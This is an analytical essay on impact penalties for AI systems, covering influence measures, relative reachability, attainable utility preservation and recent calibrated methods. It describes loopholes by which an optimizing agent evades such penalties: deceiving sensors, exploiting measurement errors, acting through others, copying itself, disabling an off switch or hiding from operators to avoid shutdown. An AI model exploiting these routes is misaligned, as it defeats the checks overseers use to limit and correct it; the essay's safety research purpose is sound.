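Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Measuring Influence in Avoiding Undesired Future*, propose a goal-relative measure for someone who expects a bad event and wants to know what to change. They consider variables that take their values one after another, ending with an outcome Y. At each step, the decision-maker can either set the variable, if that is possible, or let it take its natural value and perhaps observe it. The influence power of a variable V is

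max over v of P*(success | V set to v) − average over v of P*(success | V = v naturally)

P* is the probability of success if the decision-maker makes the best possible choices from then on.

Take a greenhouse lamp that is on half the time. The soil is dry when the lamp is on, and moist half the time when it is off. Seedlings survive half the time if they have both light and moist soil, and never otherwise. Switching the lamp on or off makes no difference by itself, so its average causal effect is zero. But a gardener who can also water the soil should turn the lamp on and then water, which gives a survival rate of ½. If the gardener leaves the lamp to chance and waters anyway, the rate is ¼. The lamp's influence power is therefore ¼. (The numbers are from Tao and colleagues, whose appendix misprints the average causal effect as 0.64.)

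A variable can have influence power even when it isn't a cause of the outcome in the causal graph. In another example, half of all patients have an allergy. A drug cures every patient without the allergy but never helps those with it, and 40% of patients recover without the drug. A skin test has no effect on recovery, but it detects the allergy nine times in ten. With the test, the doctor can choose the right treatment more often, and 68% of patients recover. Without it, the best policy is to give everyone the drug, and 50% recover. One patient in ten would get the test anyway, so the baseline recovery rate is 51.8%, and the test's influence power is 0.68 − 0.518 = 0.162.

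| Variable | Average causal effect | Influence power |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse lamp | 0 | 0.25 |
| Skin test | 0 | 0.16 |
| Drug | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Manager's order, when we can set the secretary's message | 0.64 | 0 |
| Consumer demand, when it reveals the state of the economy | 0.08 | −0.15 |

The test scores higher than the drug, although only the drug acts on the patient. In the fourth row, a secretary relays the manager's order and the staff carry it out, each correctly nine times in ten. The manager's order makes a large difference if we leave the secretary alone, but none if we can replace the secretary's message. In the last row, the best marketing strategy depends on the economy, which a firm can judge only from consumer demand. If the firm sets demand itself, it loses this clue, and its chance of success falls from 65% to 50%.

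The skin test seems to violate the zero-influence criterion because the causal graph leaves out the doctor, who reads the result and decides on the drug. If we added an arrow for that decision, the test would be a cause of recovery. Influence power therefore depends on what else the decision-maker can observe and change. If the doctor already knows who is allergic, the test's influence power is zero, and so is the lamp's if nobody can water the soil.

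If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, influence power is just a difference in expected utility, the kind of measure that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found uninteresting. The default here is to leave V alone and then choose as well as possible. The examples suggest that such a measure can still be informative if we choose the default carefully and account for later decisions.

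Tao and colleagues tested a strategy of changing only variables with positive influence power on three simulated tasks and a model of a coral reef in Bermuda. They compared it with five other strategies, including one that selects variables by their causal effects. In a medical task, their strategy succeeded 65% of the time, and none of the others exceeded 52%. In a farming task where one variable mattered most, it had no advantage. For the reef, it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 73% for changing every available variable. But the reef model consists of linear equations fitted to 50 observations, so this result doesn't show that the same changes would work on the real reef.

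## Which criteria an impact penalty needs

Tao and colleagues' gardener wants as much influence over the seedlings as possible. A designer who uses an impact penalty treats influence as a cost instead. The AI system then chooses its actions to maximise

R(s, a) − λ · μ(s, a)

Here R is the reward for taking action a in situation s, μ is an influence measure, and λ is the weight of the influence penalty. If λ is zero, the penalty has no effect, and if λ is large enough, the system does nothing.

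*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains why one might want such a penalty. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. We could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but we can't list everything else the robot might damage, and a general penalty on influence is supposed to cover what we leave out.

### Measuring and optimising

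Random errors that are tolerable in a measure used only to describe influence become a problem when it is used as a penalty, because a system minimizing the penalty favors plans whose influence is underestimated. Suppose a system is considering a thousand destructive plans, each with a true influence of 10, and the measure's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Measuring a single plan gives the right answer on average. But a system that looks for the plan with the lowest penalty will find one with a measured influence of about 6.8, or about 5.1 if it has a million plans to choose from. The penalty therefore understates the system's influence more as the system considers more plans.

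The system may also be able to influence the measurement itself. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proves that a causal graph allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path runs from the agent's decision through that variable to the agent's utility. A penalty puts the measured influence on such a path, and often also the sensors and human reports used to measure it. The agent may then get more utility by deceiving a sensor than by leaving the world alone.

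Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, warns that a penalty may work while a system is weak and fail once the system discovers more options. Testing therefore can't fully rule out this failure.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The simplest penalty applies to any difference between the present state of the world and its initial state. Amodei and colleagues point out that a system with this penalty would also resist changes made by nature or people.

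Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, charge for lost possibilities instead. Let R(x; y) measure how easily an agent in state x could reach state y, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. If s is the present state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and there are N states in all, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 ), over every state y

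Suppose a room has two vases, each intact or broken, and the time it takes to reach a state doesn't matter. From the baseline with both intact, all four combinations are reachable. If the robot breaks one vase, only two remain reachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of ½. If it breaks both, only one remains reachable and the penalty is ¾. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases.

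Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect under the i-th of these if it took action a and then pursued that reward as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing:

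Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

A common choice for Scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing), which keeps the result from depending on the size of the auxiliary rewards.

The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the designer cares about. In small simulated grid worlds, Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough. They attribute this to links between goals, since breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the designer's.

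Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Avoiding shutdown raises an agent's ability to achieve almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would allow an agent that expects to be shut down to hide from its operators. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder desirable changes.

### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

More recent researchers have kept the form of the penalty but changed what goes into it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the Q-values, which are hard to compute, with scores qᵢ from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models:

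Δ(s, a) = Σ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

where a₀ is a safe baseline action. They also adjust λ after each step:

λ(next) = λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 10% and η is 0.1, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each safe action lowers it by 0.01, so λ settles where about one action in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate can't exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

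They tested this on text-based adventure games with ethical choices. In one game, an unpenalised language model committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a target of 10%, the rate dropped to 10.9%, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. But Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is better suited to controlling a long-run rate than to preventing extremely rare catastrophes. Because λ rises only after the system has caused some harm, the method can't protect against harm that can happen only once.

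Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of attainable utility preservation based on the agent's beliefs. It ranks fourth in a strict priority order of five objectives, below deference to humans, access to the off switch and truthfulness, and above task reward. No task reward, however large, can therefore outweigh the penalty for extra influence. But a measure that wrongly penalizes harmless actions could block useful work.

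*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises only harm. It subtracts from the outcome a multiple of the action's harm rate relative to a reference action. For a patient with early-stage disease, the harm might be a surgical complication that a milder treatment would have avoided.

### Effects that cost nothing

If a measure assigns zero to some kind of real influence, a penalty based on that measure does not limit how much of it the system has. For example, the average causal effect gives each of the two independent switches zero influence on the hallway light, so a penalty based on it would let the system flip either switch without being penalized.

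Penalties near zero for harmful actions are almost as bad. In Overman and Bayati's method, a λ of B/κ is enough to prevent harm if no action's value exceeds the baseline's by more than B and every harmful action has a penalty Δ of at least κ. If B is 1 and κ is 0.5, a λ of 2 is enough. But if the overseers can barely tell some harmful action from the baseline and κ is 0.01, λ may have to be 100, which would subtract 50 from the value of a harmless but unusual action with a Δ of 0.5.

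A penalty based on mutual information has a worse problem, because a source that never varies has no mutual information with anything. Suppose a controller gets a reward of 1 for opening a valve that floods a field, and a penalty of 1 per bit of mutual information between its action and the field. If it opens the valve half the time, its average reward is 0.5 and its penalty is 1. If it opens the valve nine times in ten, its average reward is 0.9 and its penalty is 0.469. If it always opens the valve, its reward is 1 and its penalty is 0, so it does best by flooding the field every time.

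Channel capacity, or empowerment, avoids this because it counts what the controller could do. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising it and found three other faults:

- A button that cuts off power to a million houses adds only one bit.
- Someone who writes down everything a robot does gives the robot maximum empowerment, even if nobody reads the notes.
- A robot could lower its empowerment by destroying a vase, since it would then no longer have the option of breaking it.

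Penalising a loss of empowerment doesn't work either. Krakovna and colleagues note that a robot that destroys a dish of sushi and replaces it with a vase may have the same empowerment as before. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds that rewarding empowerment would encourage interference, and finds no clear way to define an empowerment-based measure that avoids this.

Locality creates its own loophole, because a system penalized only for its direct effects can avoid the penalty by acting through someone else, as a manager can act through a secretary.

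Backups can also hide influence. Arbital describes a problem that Stuart Armstrong noticed, in which two AI systems have the same task and each would take over if the other stopped. Each can calculate that the result would be the same without it, as with Suzy and Billy's rocks, so neither is penalized. A single system could also build a backup to avoid the penalty. To prevent this, we have to compare the actual outcome with the outcome if none of the systems had acted.

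Dividing the influence fairly among the systems involved would let a system reduce its penalty by copying itself. Suppose a flood has an influence of 2, λ is 1, and any system involved in the flood earns a reward of 1. A single system would lose 1 by causing the flood, so it refrains. If it makes nine copies of itself, each able to cause the flood alone, each of the ten has a Shapley share of 0.2 and gains 0.8. Penalizing every copy for the whole flood removes this advantage.

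### Discounts for large effects

Additivity matters more for a penalty than for a description because an additive measure can't have an upper limit. On a bounded scale, extra influence eventually adds almost nothing to the penalty. Suppose a system can turn coins that always show tails into independent fair coins. The total variation for n coins is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the first coin adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. With KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one, each coin adds 1 bit. The table shows the net result if each coin earns the system 0.1 and λ is 1.

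| Coins changed | Reward | Total variation | Net | KL divergence | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.875 | −0.575 | 3 | −2.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 | −9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.000 | 9 | 100 | −90 |

Total variation deters the system from changing one coin but not from changing a hundred. Raising λ to 5 only moves the break-even point to about 50 coins.

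Relative reachability has the same problem. In a room full of vases, each broken vase halves the number of reachable combinations, so breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, and the tenth again adds about 0.001. Relative reachability is more sensitive to the size of an effect than the cruder measure it replaced, but only for the first few vases.

Another mistake is to square the measure, perhaps to tolerate small effects and deter large ones. One act with an influence of 4 then gets a penalty of 16, but four acts with an influence of 1 each get a total penalty of only 4. Splitting the same change into a hundred equal acts reduces the total to 0.16. We could square the running total of influence instead, but the system could then leave part of the work to a successor whose total starts at zero.

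Attainable utility preservation can reward the opposite behaviour. Suppose there are ten vases and ten auxiliary goals, each of which rewards keeping one vase intact from the next moment on. Smashing all ten in one act reduces every Qᵢ to zero, so the penalty before scaling equals the scale, and the agent loses λ in reward. If the agent smashes them one at a time, the scale shrinks with each vase, and it loses λ/10, λ/9 and so on up to λ, for a total of 2.9λ. The agent therefore loses less reward by doing all the damage at once. Without the scale, it would lose the same amount either way. Overman and Bayati leave the scale out, since they adjust λ anyway.

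Monotonicity prevents a system from reducing its penalty by doing further damage. In Steudel's example with dependent switches, cutting both wires has a lower causal strength than cutting one, so a system that had already decided to cut the first wire would receive a smaller penalty if it also cut the second.

### Invariance in a chaotic world

Some invariance to the units of reward is useful, because the penalty's weight λ means little if the penalty changes with those units. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a constant multiplies their penalty by the same constant, which can be cancelled by dividing the penalty by a scale term that grows by the same factor.

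A system that builds its own model of the world may also change the variables in that model. Amodei and colleagues observe that a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how it is described. Arbital gives the example of a penalty on the movement of atoms that drops to zero when the system concludes that there are no atoms, only quarks.

Full invariance goes too far, however. Like the doubling map, the weather magnifies tiny differences, so lifting a cup today could change the position of nearly every air molecule next year. A measure that is invariant under all relabellings can't treat this as a smaller change than a hurricane that the system causes on purpose. If both actions score the maximum of 1, and the system earns 1 for lifting the cup and 1.01 for the hurricane, its options are worth

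- 1 − λ for lifting the cup,
- 1.01 − λ for causing the hurricane,
- 0 for doing nothing.

No value of λ makes the system choose the cup. Below 1.01 it causes the hurricane, and above 1.01 it does nothing.

Armstrong suggested a way around this in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. The system estimates the probability of each outcome if it acts and if it doesn't, then compares the two estimates. If it estimates a 5% chance of a hurricane either way, the difference is zero. If it instead estimated the probability that the two futures differ in whether a hurricane occurs, the answer would be 9.5%, assuming hurricanes in one are independent of those in the other. A hurricane the system causes deliberately still counts in full, because the system predicts it.

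Armstrong also proposed comparing only broad features of the world. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* objected that the system might then use enormous power to cancel its own butterfly effects and force those features back to where they would have been. Comparing estimates weakens this incentive, since the penalty doesn't count effects that the system can't predict. But it also gives the system a reason not to find out what its actions will do. Arbital discusses whether such a system could release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. A penalty on the expected number of victims would rule this out, but someone would have to choose that variable in advance.

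### Intuition, computation and errors

People's causal judgements are a poor target for a penalty, because they depend on rules, and a system could lower its penalty by getting a rule changed. Intuitive cases are still useful as tests, especially those where a formula gives a low value to an obvious disaster.

An impact penalty must be computable, because the system has to evaluate it for every action it considers. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact version of relative reachability isn't practical beyond grid worlds, since it compares all pairs of states. A hundred objects that can each be intact or broken have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. An approximation is acceptable if it doesn't understate large effects. A certified lower bound on mutual information would be a bad choice, because any influence beyond what can be certified from the sample would go unpenalized.

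Robustness matters because, as in the example of the thousand plans, the system will look for errors in its favour. Errors that make the penalty too large can also cause trouble. KL divergence from the action's distribution to the default is infinite if the action makes possible anything that the default rules out, even with a probability of one in a billion. With the order reversed, it is infinite if the action rules out anything the default allows. Arbital describes a proposed penalty whose denominator could approach zero, which alarmed Eliezer Yudkowsky. A system with such a penalty would devote all its effort to making tiny risks even smaller.

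### What would have happened otherwise

None of these criteria determines the baseline, yet every penalty of this kind has to compare the result of an action with something. Researchers have mainly considered three options:

- The starting state, before the agent did anything.
- Inaction, the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted.
- Stepwise inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until now but skipped its latest action.

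Krakovna and colleagues use a vase on a conveyor belt to show how the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines differ. The vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Suppose the penalty is 1 when the vase's condition differs from the baseline. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken, so the agent receives a penalty of 1 at every later step while the vase is intact. It can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Under stepwise inaction, the agent receives a single penalty of 1 for the rescue. Leaving the vase alone then adds no penalty, and putting it back adds another 1.

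In the experiments, several penalties with the inaction baseline made the agent put the vase back. Arbital describes a more alarming case where a system cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been.

The starting state baseline fails in a different way. On another conveyor belt, a dish of sushi is moving towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because the customer can't undo eating it.

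Stepwise inaction therefore looks best of the three. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) chose it because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction. But stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. In an example from Turner and colleagues, operators will shut an agent down unless it disables the off switch within two steps. The agent can still disable the switch in the second step after doing nothing in the first, so disabling it immediately seems to make little difference. With one auxiliary reward for staying on and the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown would give 250. Simulating what happens if the agent does nothing for several more steps fixes this.

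Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five grid worlds. The full method, which uses a stepwise inaction baseline, simulated steps and a penalty on both gains and losses, avoided all five side effects. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent disabled the off switch and interfered with a moving pallet. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled the switch again.

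Doing nothing isn't always safe, however. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash, so a penalty measured against doing nothing wouldn't count coffee spilled on the seats. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but that is hard to define for tasks in general. Overman and Bayati's guarantee also assumes a baseline action that causes no loss. Their adventure games have no option to do nothing, so their baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and identifying that action already requires a judgement about values.

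### Turner's list

In 2018, Turner drew up 16 requirements for an impact measure. They fall roughly into these groups:

- Generality: the measure should work with any goal, in any computable environment and under any representation of the world, and it shouldn't depend on human values.
- Naturalness: it should express one clear concept, and it shouldn't need arbitrary patches.
- Size: the penalty should be proportional to the size of an effect and to how irreversible it is.
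- Human control: the measure should never make a system harder to correct, and it should penalise plans that would be disastrous if someone switched the system off halfway through.
- Loopholes: a system shouldn't gain by pushing the world back to what it would have been, by stopping other people from changing things, or by getting them to do its damage. It also shouldn't want to escape the measure later or build successors without it.
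- Assurance: designers should be able to compute the measure at a reasonable cost, know the maximum impact before they switch the system on, and trust the measure without having to list every way it could fail.

The list covers several incentives that the axioms for causal strength leave out, because Janzing and colleagues weren't designing a measure for anyone to optimise against. But a useless penalty can satisfy nearly all of its criteria. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave an example where a system can get a reward of at most 1 and gets 0 by doing nothing. If every other policy carries a penalty of 2, the system will never do anything. Turner replied that this penalty fails the requirement of naturalness, as Shah had admitted. In July 2020, Turner wrote in a note added to the list that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures, and pointed readers to his later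 series *Reframing Impact*.

### Values, safety and usefulness

Shah's example is part of a broader objection, which he restated in March 2019. He thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful (still letting the system do useful things) at once. In his view, researchers had concentrated on objectivity and safety and said little about usefulness.

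His example was AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players. If people had cared enormously about human superiority at Go, building it would have been a catastrophe. A measure that doesn't depend on what people value would score AlphaGo the same in that world as in ours, so it must either allow AlphaGo in both or forbid it in both.

Turner answered that human goals don't have this form. A low-impact system could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it later, if only by switching it off. He argued that real catastrophes destroy our ability to achieve many different goals, which is what attainable utility preservation measures. Another commenter replied that people may well have goals that a single event could ruin, such as never causing extreme suffering. Turner conceded that his method does nothing about suffering inside a system's own simulations, though he doubted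 that our goals are so absolute.

Turner also challenged critics to describe a catastrophe with a low objective impact. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, responded that the likely catastrophe is a gradual one, in which AI systems make the world change faster and faster until people no longer understand it well enough to steer it. He asked in what sense this involves more impact than what we want AI to do, which is to help us through a period of rapid change. Turner replied that limiting each system's influence would at least slow the change, provided that the systems' combined effect didn't exceed the sum of their limits.

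That condition is a form of additivity and isn't easy to meet. Each of the three links in the error-correcting code has zero strength, but together they have a strength of 1 bit, so three systems could each cut one link without exceeding any limit.

I think Shah's objection is right about measures in bits, which give a lamp and a dam the same number. It is less clearly right about attainable utility preservation, though even there the auxiliary goals determine which losses count, and random goals have worked only in tiny worlds. The recent methods mostly give up objectivity. Overman and Bayati's overseers in the adventure games score harm, honesty and fairness, and a harm rate requires someone to define harm. This makes the penalty more useful but loses part of its original appeal. Turner wanted a measure that didn't depend on human values because it would still protect us if we failed to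 teach the system our values.

Arbital suggests a more modest use, in which the measure lists a plan's effects in order of size so that human operators can approve or reject the largest. The operators would judge which effects are acceptable, and the measure would only have to include every large effect in the list.

For a measure that serves as a penalty, the criteria compare as follows.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
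|---|---|---|
| Zero influence | Necessary | Any real effect with a value of zero is free, and a charge for inaction encourages interference |
| Locality | Dispensable | The system could avoid the penalty by acting through others |
| Invariance to units | Useful | We can adjust λ instead, as long as the units stay fixed |
| Invariance to all relabelling | Dispensable | In a chaotic world, lifting a cup can cost as much as causing a hurricane |
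| Monotonicity | Necessary | Otherwise further damage can lower the penalty |
| Additivity | Necessary | Otherwise the system gains by splitting its acts, combining them or adding more |
| Fair division | Dispensable | A system could reduce its share by copying itself |
| Agreement with intuitive cases | Useful | Clear cases expose loopholes, but judgements of blame depend on rules |
| Computability | Necessary | The system must evaluate every option, though an approximation will do if it doesn't understate large effects |
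| Robustness | Necessary | The system will look for errors in its favour |
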